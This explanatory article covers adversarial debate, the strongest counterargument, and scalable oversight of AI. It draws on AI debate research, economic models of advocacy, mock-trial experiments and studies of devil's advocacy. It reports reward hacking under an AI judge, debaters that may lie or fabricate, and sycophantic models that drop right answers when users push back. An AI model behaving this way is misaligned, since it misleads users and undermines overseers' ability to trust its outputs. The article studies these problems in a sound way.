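# Adversarial Debate and the Strongest Counterargument as Tests of AI Claims

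## What does it mean to test a claim by adversarial argument?

Testing a claim by adversarial argument means that someone with a reason to defeat the claim argues against it, and a third party decides whether it holds up. Criminal courts work this way. Scientific peer review is a milder form, in which a referee looks for faults in a paper before a journal accepts it. Since 2018, researchers have also studied adversarial argument as a way to check the answers of AI systems and to train those systems to give better ones.

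Adversarial argument is of interest as a test because large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now give people arguments they could not have produced themselves, such as long derivations or audits of a complicated schedule. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a user cannot tell whether to accept such an argument's conclusion just by reading it. The user may lack the time or expertise to follow every step.

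### Four responses to an answer that is hard to check

The judge is the person or model that reads the arguments and decides which answer is right. A judge can assess such an answer directly, hear one adviser, ask for the strongest counterargument, or hear two opposed debaters.

In direct assessment, the judge relies on its own knowledge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, use a version of it as a baseline, giving the judge only a question and two possible answers. A form of argument helps only if judges score higher with it than on this baseline. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, make a similar comparison by asking each judge to answer before and after the arguments.

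In consultancy, a term from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions, but nobody argues against the adviser. Michael and colleagues assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time because they wanted a worst case. In "open" consultancy, the adviser picks its own answer, which is closer to what happens when somebody asks a chatbot a question and then asks it to explain its answer.

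An explanation from a single adviser can mislead people as easily as it informs them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from an invented model called Theta. The answers varied in whether they were right, whether they included an explanation, and whether they included clickable sources. Explanations made people more likely to rely on Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, which also gave them a reason to doubt the answer.

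A judge can look for such material by asking for the strongest counterargument, the available objection that would do most to change a careful judge's mind. Experiments usually build this request into a format where a proposer offers an answer and a critic assesses or attacks it. The critic's instructions vary. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic agree or disagree with the proposer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, told the critic in one prompt to confirm correct solutions and raise only material flaws, and in another to present the strongest evidence against the solution. These instructions affect how a judge should read the result. If the critic was free to agree, its disagreement alone is some evidence against the answer. A critic told to attack will attack right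 answers too, so the judge can learn only from the content of the objection.

In a debate, two people or models argue against each other before a judge. Each is rewarded for convincing the judge of its side, and one side's gain is the other's loss. For instance, Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words, and then the judge chose between them.

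Adversarial debate can require a debater to defend an answer they think is wrong. After Samuel Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), an audience member suggested something closer to peer review, where authors argue for what they believe. Bowman replied that nobody can safely assume a language model is arguing for what it believes. In Bowman's view, the situation is more like a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect.

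Elasky and colleagues order the formats by how much argument the judge sees: the answer alone, the answer with a one-sided defence, and the answer with both a defence and a critic. Comparing the last two shows what opposition contributes. In assigned consultancy, however, the adviser must defend a falsehood half the time and so advises poorly. Kenton and colleagues said in 2024 that this probably makes it an easy baseline for debate to beat. Open consultancy is a fairer baseline.

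### Why one line of argument can stand in for many

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed debate for AI systems, explains the idea with a question about where to go on holiday. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue before a human judge.

Alice first suggests Alaska. The judge cannot easily assess this suggestion on its own without knowing whether a better destination exists. Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge now leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind.

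The debate does not end when the judge feels certain. The judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's opening, having forgotten about the passport, and just as sure of Alaska after Alice's objection, not knowing about the expedited service.

The debaters leave out many points, including that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and that Hawaii is both warm and in the United States. A complete case for any destination would be a tree, in which every claim branches into possible objections and every objection into possible replies. No judge could read the whole tree, but the debate follows only one path through it.

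That path is still evidence about the rest of the tree, because each debater wants to win and picks the most damaging move it can find. If Alice attacks Bali over the passport, she presumably had no better attack. If Bob refutes it, the attacks she passed over would probably have failed too. The same reasoning applies to the opening answers. Suppose the judge can rank any two destinations. If Alice names a mediocre one, Bob can name a better one and win, so her best opening is the best destination. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where the right first move depends on every possible continuation, yet an onlooker can learn something about which moves were good from one game between strong players.

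A debater who changes position loses. If Alice proposes Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice replies "Wait, no, Hawaii", Bob should win, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska. Irving and colleagues accept that this rule would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they are interested in debaters already trained to use the best arguments available.

The inference from path to tree depends on the players' skill, because the judge cannot tell an objection that Alice overlooked from one that does not exist. Michael and colleagues recruited their debaters mainly from a university debating team, and even so, in 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater with the correct answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. The example also assumes that Bob is telling the truth about the two weeks. If he made it up, Alice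 has to be able to show the judge that he did. The proposal therefore assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, and Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in any particular setting as a question for experiment.

Debate experiments need a judge who has less information or ability than the debaters, since otherwise the judge would not need their help. Many use an information gap, in which the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot. In Michael and colleagues' study, the debaters read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters on average, while the judge saw only the question, two answers, the arguments and short verbatim quotations. Other studies show the judge the whole problem and rely on a difference in ability. Elasky and colleagues did this with programming problems and visual logic puzzles, using weaker models to judge stronger ones. With an information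 gap, a debater can help by quoting the right passage. When the judge already sees everything, the debater has to help the judge reason. This is harder, so good results with hidden sources do not show that debaters will manage it.

### Debate for a verdict and debate for training

The holiday debate settles one question for one judge, but Irving and colleagues' larger aim was to train AI systems by having them debate.

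Developers commonly refine a language model by reinforcement learning, in which a rater scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from people, usually through a second model that imitates their ratings. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model does the rating. Both methods depend on the rater's judgment. As Michael and colleagues note, if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training will produce a model that merely sounds truthful.

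Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for the supervisor to check unaided. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe the problem as how to give accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time. Debate is one proposed solution, in which the rater reads an opponent's case against an answer before scoring it.

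In the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, a judge model assessed each exchange eight times, and each side's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. If six verdicts favoured the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The game is effectively zero-sum because the rewards always add up to one, so one side can gain only what the other loses. The same model played both roles under different prompts. This is self-play, in which a model trains by competing against copies of itself, as the program AlphaZero did at Go. As the model gets better at finding faults, it also has to get better at producing answers without them.

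In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post that shares its title with the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that when they deploy a model trained with debate, they keep only the proposer's first response and discard everything after it, so the user never sees a critic. Debate training therefore succeeds if the model's answers improve, whereas a debate held to reach a verdict succeeds if the judge decides correctly. Michael (2024) made this distinction in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the state of the field, saying that experiments had shown that the supervisor could become more accurate, but researchers wanted to train the models to be more accurate.

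Results for one use do not carry over to the other in either direction. A judge that reaches good verdicts on ordinary arguments before training may fail against a model that has spent a long training run learning which arguments earn the judge's approval. Kenton and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a model against an AI judge with no critic. The rewards kept rising while the accuracy of the answers peaked and then fell. This is called reward hacking, where a model raises its measured reward without doing the intended task better.

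Conduct that would make a debate unreliable for someone using it to reach a decision may be tolerable when the debate is used for training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues against the solution whether or not it is correct. They would count the protocol as working even if the critic lies, provided the proposer's first answers are correct.

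Even the value of a particular speech can differ between judging a debate and training a model. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates, the judges' verdicts did not measurably change. When Kenton and colleagues trained with an even weaker judge, reward hacking set in sooner, and an extra round of argument made up for it. The two studies used different tasks and models, so the contrast does not prove that rebuttals matter only in training, but it is a reason not to drop them from training because of a verdict experiment. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study used models with no debate training, and they describe its results as no direct evidence about debate as a training method.

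AI researchers also use "debate" for a different method, in which several models discuss a question, revise their answers and then vote, with no judge to persuade. *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes most of the improvement from this method to the simple majority vote.

### How much a surviving claim gains

How much more a judge should believe a claim after it survives an attack depends on how often false claims survive too. The likelihood ratio measures this as how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

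Suppose a judge hears a critic attack 200 answers, 100 right and 100 wrong, and upholds 90 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. A right answer survives with probability 0.9 and a wrong one with probability 0.3, so survival has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. Of the 120 answers that survive, 90 are right, so the judge's confidence in a surviving answer should rise from 50% to 75%.

The general rule multiplies odds:

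odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The probability that a surviving answer is right depends as much on the share of answers that were right to begin with as on the test. If only one answer in five had been right, surviving the same critic before the same judge would have moved the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. The answer would still be more likely wrong than right.

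Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 is worthless, however impressive it feels, because it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found a ratio close to 1 in open consultancy, where the adviser convinced the judge equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. A critic can also push the ratio towards 1, either by being too weak to expose false claims or by being so persuasive that the judge rejects true claims along with false ones.

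The design of a test occasionally fixes the likelihood ratio in advance. Zhang and colleagues describe a conference organiser who verifies a claim that a schedule has no conflicts by checking one of its requirements at random. With 20 requirements, a schedule that contains a conflict passes at most 95% of the time, while a sound one always passes if the organiser makes no mistake. One pass is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of at least 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05. Passing 60 independent random checks raises the ratio to at least 21. These figures hold however persuasive the model is, because the organiser randomly chooses which requirement to check. A debate in ordinary language has no such figure, so researchers have to estimate one by running debates on questions whose answers they already know.

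## When do opposed advocates bring out the truth?

Economists have studied this question with mathematical models in which people with a stake in a decision hold evidence that the judge lacks. These models let economists work out how often the judge will be wrong and which assumptions that result depends on.

### One seller with evidence to hide

The simplest case has one interested party and no opponent. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a seller who can keep quiet about a product's faults but cannot lie about them.

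Suppose used cars of one model are equally likely to be worth $1,000, $2,000, and so on up to $10,000. Every seller has an inspection certificate showing the car's true value, which the seller can show or hide but not forge.

A buyer might start by offering the average value, $5,500, for any car without a certificate. Every seller whose car is worth $6,000 or more would then show the certificate. The remaining cars would be worth $3,000 on average, so a buyer who realised this would offer only $3,000, and the sellers of the $4,000 and $5,000 cars would show their certificates too. The offer would fall to $2,000 and then to $1,500, with another seller showing a certificate each time. In the end the buyer assumes that any car without a certificate is the worst one, and no seller gains by withholding a certificate.

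This works only if the buyer knows a lot, including what sellers want and that every seller has a certificate. If half of the sellers never had one, a seller who has one but whose car is worth $4,000 or less can hide it and pass for one of them. Cars without certificates are then worth about $4,640 on average, and a buyer who pays that price overpays for the worst ones. A naive buyer who keeps offering $5,500 does even worse.

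### An opponent in place of a sceptical judge

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked whether competition between interested parties could protect a naive judge, who takes evidence at face value without considering what is missing. They found that it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Any wrong decision then leaves at least one party worse off than the right decision would, and that party can correct the decision by producing the missing evidence.

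For example, suppose a judge must decide how much an insurer owes the owner of a flooded warehouse. The judge starts from a standard figure of $50,000 and adjusts it for each document. Four documents exist, and both sides have copies of all of them:

| Document | Effect on the award |
|---|---|
| Receipt for a ruined machine | +$30,000 |
| Letters cancelling orders | +$10,000 |
| Record showing that a pump was already broken | −$20,000 |
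| Photographs of stock that the owner moved to safety | −$15,000 |

The correct award is $55,000. If only the owner speaks, the judge sees the first two documents and awards $90,000. If only the insurer speaks, the judge sees the last two and awards $15,000. If both speak, the judge sees all four and awards $55,000, although neither side tried to give a fair account and the judge only added up the amounts.

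A sceptical judge who heard only the owner could also arrive at $55,000 but, without an opponent to bring up the two other documents, would have to know that they existed and roughly what was in them.

### Forgery, unequal budgets and shared secrets

Suppose the insurer forges an invoice that lowers the judge's award by another $25,000, to $30,000. The owner has already produced every genuine document that helps, so the only remedy is to expose the forgery.

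Some models allow false claims. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) describe a model by Lipman and Seppi in which debaters can make unproven claims and present evidence to refute each other's. The judge needs very little proof in that model, because the judge can believe a party until the opponent refutes it. In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, Emons and Fluet let both sides falsify evidence at a cost. Both sides exaggerate, but each exaggerates less than when it testifies alone. Opposition can therefore still help when lying is possible, provided that lying is costly or the opponent can refute the lies.

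The result also fails if one side cannot afford to look for its evidence. If the owner can afford to trace the machine receipt but not the cancelled orders, the judge awards $45,000. In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains (2008) compared trials in which the parties run the investigation with trials in which the state does. They found that party-run trials always achieve a given level of justice at a lower social cost. However, each party's wealth limits what it can investigate, which can produce large inequalities. When the state runs the investigation, it can control all the spending.

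Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, treat the two systems as ways of estimating a quantity and find that neither is always better. In the inquisitorial system, a neutral investigator takes the average of a sample. In the adversarial system, each advocate produces their most favourable finding, and the judge works from the difference between the two.

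The second method can mislead the judge when the two sides have unequal budgets. Suppose findings fall evenly between 0 and 100, the right answer is 50, and the judge takes the midpoint between the two sides' best findings. If each side can gather nine findings, the side arguing for a high number will present about 90 on average and the other side about 10, so the midpoint is 50. If the side arguing for a low number can gather only one finding, that finding will average 50, and the midpoint rises to about 70, which is 20 points too high even though all the evidence is genuine.

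Both sides may also want to keep the same relevant fact from the judge, as the legal scholar Mirjan Damaska (1975) points out in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*. Suppose the insurer's own surveyor had approved a faulty drain at the warehouse, and the owner had known about the fault. Revealing this would lower the award by $10,000, so the owner will not mention it. The insurer would save $10,000 but might face claims from its other customers, so it will not mention it either.

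Both parties have reason to hide a fact that would change the verdict only when interests outside the dispute are at stake. If they care only about the verdict, and one side's gain is the other's loss, then one of them will want the judge to hear any such fact.

### Who should look for the evidence

In an adversarial procedure, the usual one in England and the United States, the parties find and present the evidence and the judge mostly listens. In an inquisitorial procedure, common in continental Europe, the judge helps investigate and questions the witnesses. Shin (1998) found in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* that the adversarial procedure is strictly better even when the investigating judge is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. This is because an adversarial judge can decide who bears the burden of proof, meaning who loses if nobody proves anything.

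Suppose a landlord and a tenant disagree about whether the tenant paid the rent, and the judge initially thinks each is equally likely to be right. A tenant who paid can prove it 90% of the time, and a landlord who wasn't paid can prove it 50% of the time. If neither produces proof, the judge should rule against the tenant, because a tenant who had paid could probably have proved it. The judge is then wrong only when the tenant paid but has no proof, which happens in 5% of all cases.

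An investigating judge who discovers the truth 70% of the time, the average of the two parties' rates, must guess in the other 30% of cases and will be wrong in half of them, for an error rate of 15%. In this simplified example, the adversarial judge does better only because one party can prove its case more often than the other. If each could prove its case 70% of the time, silence from both would favour neither side, and the adversarial judge would also be wrong in 15% of cases.

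An earlier version of *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1997) adds that each improvement in an interested party's information helps more than the last, which is not true of the investigating judge's information. A better-informed tenant proves payment more often, and the judge can also infer more from the tenant's silence.

In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) tested Shin's prediction on cases where the decisive fact stayed hidden, and found that inquisitorial decisions were more accurate. Their data came from a larger experiment in which the party who deserved to lose held a damaging secret. When the other party knew nothing about the secret, and so evidently did not know what to ask for, the inquisitorial referee exposed more of the truth and decided more accurately. When the other party had a clue to the secret, the adversarial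 procedure did better on both counts.

Shin compares parties who already have their information. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask how an employer can get people to look for information when the employer cannot observe how hard they look and can pay them only according to the resulting decision.

A hypothetical company is deciding whether to expand a factory, close it or leave it alone. There is one search for reasons to expand and one for reasons to close, and each has a 60% chance of finding something. If only one search succeeds, the company acts on the result. If both succeed or both fail, it leaves the factory alone.

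If the company paid a bonus when nothing changed, the investigator could earn it by doing no work, so the company has to pay the bonus when it makes a change. The investigator then has a 60% chance of the bonus after searching on one side. Searching on both sides reduces the chance to 48%, because the investigator needs exactly one success (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so no bonus, however large, will persuade the investigator to do the second search.

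Hiring two advocates solves the problem. The company pays one a bonus if it decides to expand the factory and the other a bonus if it decides to close the factory. An advocate who doesn't search has no chance of being paid, while one who searches has a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4), so a large enough bonus makes searching worthwhile for both. Each advocate would willingly hide evidence that favors the other side, but the other advocate is looking for that evidence too.

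### When the judge can hear only part of the evidence

In the warehouse case, the judge had time to read all four documents. Glazer and Rubinstein studied what happens when there is more evidence than the judge can take in.

One of their examples concerns two television channels, A and B. An expert has reported which channel was better each weekday, and the channel that won at least three days is better overall. The two debaters have read all five reports. The judge has read none and has time for two. A debater may present only reports that support its own side, and cannot misrepresent them.

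The reports can come out in 32 ways, and Glazer and Rubinstein count how many of these lead the judge to the wrong channel. If only channel A's debater speaks, and wins by presenting any two favourable reports, the judge is wrong in all ten cases where A won exactly two days. If the two reports must both come from Monday to Wednesday, or else be Thursday's and Friday's, the judge is wrong in only four cases. A still wins whenever it won three or more days, because it then always has such a pair. Four is the minimum number of errors with one speaker. The minimum is five if each debater presents one report at the same time, and three if one debater speaks and the other replies.

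One rule that achieves three errors fixes in advance which replies count:

| A's debater presents | B's debater wins by answering with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

The judge still goes wrong in three cases. If A won only Monday and Tuesday, or only Wednesday and Thursday, B has no valid answer to one of A's reports, so the judge wrongly decides for A. The third case is when A won Monday, Wednesday and Friday. The judge then wrongly decides for B, because B can answer any of A's reports.

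The table looks arbitrary, since every report carries equal weight, but it works because the judge learns from the reports that B's debater passes over. If A presents Monday's report and B answers with Thursday's, the judge can infer that B did not have Tuesday's. People seem to reason this way without a table. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students whether Wednesday's or Thursday's report was the better answer to Tuesday's, and about 69% chose Wednesday's. The strongest counterargument may therefore depend on the argument it answers, even when the two facts are unrelated.

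Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a procedure with no errors. A's debater names three days that A won, without presenting reports, and B's debater wins by showing that B won one of them. The judge reads at most one report. Like Irving and colleagues' holiday debate, this procedure relies on an opponent who knows which claim is false and can prove it.

### Experiments with mock trials

In a 1972 experiment, John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested whether the adversarial system protects a judge from prejudice. As Damaska describes it, student judges heard 50 short statements about a tavern fight and decided whether the defendant had acted in lawful self-defence. Half of the statements favoured the defendant. The experimenters had first led half of the judges to expect guilt by reading them similar cases in which most defendants had acted unlawfully. In the adversarial version, one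 student read the statements for the prosecution and another read those for the defence. In the other version, one student read all 50.

Among judges without the induced prejudice, the number of readers made no significant difference to the verdicts. Prejudiced judges were significantly more likely to find the defendant guilty when one person read everything. The gap was widest among judges who had so far heard only the statements against the defendant. In *Book Review*, their 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's book, Diamond and Zeisel suggest that judges discount what an open partisan tells them and listen less critically to someone who appears neutral.

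Damaska accepted these results but denied that they had anything to do with finding the truth. The case had no correct verdict, so the prejudiced judges who convicted may have been right. The judges also had no facts to establish, because the experimenters presented the statements to them as true. And the judge sat silently in both versions, although active questioning by the judge is the essence of the inquisitorial method. Damaska proposed filming a staged crime, having witnesses watch the film, and comparing each court's findings with the film.

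A second experiment tested whether advocates search harder. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, had 104 first-year law students act as attorneys in a similar case. The students bought facts with points they believed were worth money, and each further fact cost more. The experimenters assigned half of the students a side, much as a devil's advocate is assigned one, and told them to win for their client. They told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found were favourable.

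Partisans searched harder only when the facts were against them. With 25% of the facts in their favour they bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for the neutral students. At 50% and 75% the two groups did not differ significantly. The students then chose what to present to the judge, and the experimenters worked out what a judge would have heard from each kind of pair:

| Pair of attorneys | Facts found (for–against the first attorney) | Facts presented |
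|---|---|---|
| Two neutrals | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two neutrals | 25–75 | about 25–75 |
| Two partisans | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two partisans | 25–75 | about 36–64 |
| A partisan, then a neutral | 50–50 | about 60–40 |
| A partisan, then a neutral | 25–75 | about 33–67 |
| A partisan, then a neutral | 75–25 | about 88–12 |

In the mixed pairs, the partisan gained whatever the evidence was, which supports the idea that an advocate needs an opponent. With two partisans, only the side with the weaker evidence gained. Lind and colleagues saw this as protection against an unlucky search. If the full evidence is evenly balanced but the first facts found happen to favour one side, the other side's extra work reduces the imbalance. But if the full evidence really is split 25–75, the same work makes the stronger case look weaker than it is.

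Two partisans did not give the judge more facts in total. The number of different facts presented ranged from about 18 to 20 across all the pairings, with no reliable differences. One would hope for more from Dewatripont and Tirole's argument, although the experiment did not test their particular scheme, since it paid its neutral attorneys regardless of the verdict.

Diamond and Zeisel doubted that practising lawyers would behave like these students. A student had only one case, whereas a busy public defender who found bad early evidence might seek a plea bargain and spend the time on a more promising client. They also thought the experiments in the book exaggerated the difference between the two systems, since European trials also have opposing lawyers, who may question a witness after the judge has finished. Anderson and Hayden, in *Questions of Validity and Drawing Conclusions from Simulation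 Studies in Procedural Justice*, later complained that some scholars were basing policy recommendations on such simulations while disregarding their limitations. The fact-buying study is still useful evidence about what people do when assigned a side, but neither experiment measured whether judges got the right answer.

### How closely AI debate fits the models

AI debate meets some of the economic models' conditions better than a courtroom does. Its designers can make the rewards exactly opposed, so neither debater has a reputation or other customers to protect. When two copies of one AI model debate with the same limits on length and computation, neither has more resources. Rewarding each side according to the verdict also resembles Dewatripont and Tirole's scheme for getting both sides to search for evidence.

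The most important difference between AI debate and the economic models of Milgrom and Roberts and of Glazer and Rubinstein is that a language model can make things up, while debaters in those models can hide facts but never invent them. The nearest equivalent to such facts in AI debate is a verbatim quotation, like those in Michael and colleagues' experiment, but only the words of the quotation are certain. A debater can still quote selectively or misdescribe what a passage means, and the judge must rely on the opponent to point this out.

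AI debaters may also not know the decisive fact. Glazer and Rubinstein's debaters have read every report, so the judge can draw conclusions from what they leave out. Two copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things, so a fact can stay hidden even when neither copy is concealing it. A judge who treats their silence as proof that no objection exists wrongly assumes that they would know of one, like a car buyer who assumes that every seller has a certificate.

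The judges in these models are also idealised. Milgrom and Roberts' judge may be naive about motives but understands every piece of evidence correctly, and Glazer and Rubinstein's judge follows a fixed rule without error. The judge in an AI debate has to interpret free-form arguments, and may favour a debater for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as the order of the speeches.

Finally, a debate with assigned sides can make a one-sided question look closer than it is. This happened with Lind and colleagues' partisans, even though they used only genuine facts. A language model told to defend a weak answer can also produce as many arguments as its opponent, so a judge who goes by the number of arguments on each side will be less sure of the right answer than the evidence warrants.

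## Does asking for the strongest counterargument improve judgment?

A judge can ask for the best objection to a claim without staging a whole debate. John Stuart Mill gives the classic argument for doing this in chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859). He argues that a person may have good reasons for an opinion, and no one may have been able to refute them, but if that person cannot refute the reasons on the other side, or does not even know them, they have no ground for preferring either opinion.

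Mill also thinks people should hear objections "from persons who actually believe them", in their most persuasive form, and not only from a teacher who summarises the other side and then refutes it. Where an important truth has no opponents, he would have people imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could devise.

Psychologists have tested both parts of this argument, asking whether considering objections improves judgment and whether it matters that somebody believes them.

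### Looking for objections to one's own view

People tend to judge evidence less critically when it supports what they already think. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, tried to correct this in two experiments. One tested how people judge new evidence about social issues, and the other tested how they check an impression of somebody's personality. In both, prompting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced the bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

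Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a similar exercise on people with something to gain. They paired 98 business students as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed how much a judge who had read them had awarded. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they did not settle, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. The students' course grades depended on the result.

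Half of the pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. The plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by an average of $21,783 among the pairs who made no list, and by $4,676 among those who did. In earlier research, telling people about the bias had made no difference, because they thought it would affect the other side but not themselves.

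A smaller gap shows that the two sides agreed more closely, but not that they were closer to $30,560. Still, the exercise seems to help with several kinds of error. Babcock and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who listed counterarguments to their own predictions became less overconfident. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts were less swayed by a suggested figure after listing arguments against it.

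### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

In these experiments, people produced their own objections. Testing Mill's point about sincere opponents requires keeping the objections the same and changing only whether the speaker believes them. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments that did this.

In one experiment, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and used computers to discuss compensation for an injury. Every participant favoured a low award. The messages they saw from the other three were scripted. In some groups, all three agreed with the participant. In others, one of them argued for a high award, using identical arguments whether presented as sincere or as a devil's advocate requested by the experimenter.

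When the participants listed their thoughts afterwards, those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts defending their original position.

In the other experiment, which Nemeth, Brown and Rogers published in 2001, groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then suggested solutions. The experiment used three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real view was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. Which kind a group had made no difference. Participants came up with more solutions only when the dissenter was sincere and had not been assigned the role. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with somebody playing a part because they cannot hope to change that person's mind.

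These results support Mill, but they concern how people think. Neither experiment measured whether anyone reached the right answer, and there is no right amount to award for pain and suffering.

Studies that did rate the decisions found more support for devil's advocacy. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) had middle managers work on strategic planning, and groups with a devil's advocate made significantly better decisions than groups that sought consensus. *Uncovering hidden profiles*, a 2013 study, used teams whose members each held different pieces of the relevant information. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than free discussion, though it also caused more personal conflict. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of such experiments found devil's advocacy more effective than relying on an expert's unchallenged recommendation.

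The two groups of studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. An assigned opponent can be better than no opponent and still provoke less thought than a sincere one. An AI model that produces objections on request is closer to an assigned opponent.

### Asking a model whether it is sure

The simplest way to seek an objection from a chatbot is to ask "Are you sure?", but the model may respond as if the user wants a different answer. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier work that traced sycophancy partly to human raters, who reward agreement when they score a model's responses during training.

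*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that in a 2023 study by Laban and colleagues, asking models "Are you sure?" changed 46% of their answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. But a changed answer can be an improvement. *PARROT* (2025) describes an evaluation called SycEval, in which models changed position under pressure in about 58% of cases, more often from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

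Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured how often models abandon right answers and correct wrong ones when challenged. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions and then received the message "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee varied how much they could write before giving a final answer. With a limit of 96 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), one model, Qwen3-4B, abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, and its overall accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

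The effect on accuracy depends on how often the model was right to begin with:

change in accuracy = (share wrong × correction rate) − (share right × abandonment rate)

Qwen3-4B started with 66% of its answers right. With the longer replies, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers, which gained 0.34 × 43.2 = 14.7 points, and changed 13.6% of its right answers to wrong ones, which lost 0.66 × 13.6 = 9.0. A model with the same two rates that started at 90% would have gained only 4.3 points and lost 12.2. At these rates, gains and losses are equal when the starting accuracy is 76%. A more capable model would probably have different rates, but the formula shows why a challenge that helps on hard questions can do harm on easy ones.

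Giving a model room to reason may not help when a question requires little reasoning. *Not One Belief* tested short factual answers and found that challenges that gave no argument led models to abandon right answers but not to correct wrong ones. Lee's models could compare four options, but a model that has misremembered a date may have no information to reason from.

Frontier models also react to challenges in very different ways. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) had eleven commercial models give an answer, receive one line of pushback and answer again. They also ran a control without the pushback and subtracted the changes that happened anyway. Some lines stated the opposite opinion, and others only questioned the answer. On moral questions, the models that gave way most to an opposing opinion were not the ones that gave way most to questioning. Claude Sonnet 5 changed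 its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, but only 4 points more often when the user mildly questioned its answer.

Arithmetic problems made it possible to tell whether a model had corrected a mistake or just given in. Without pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed numerical work in 15% of its second replies. Under most of the polite challenges, that share rose to between 70% and 91%, and at least 84% of the replies with such work ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. A user who sees only that the answer has changed cannot tell whether the model corrected a mistake or gave in.

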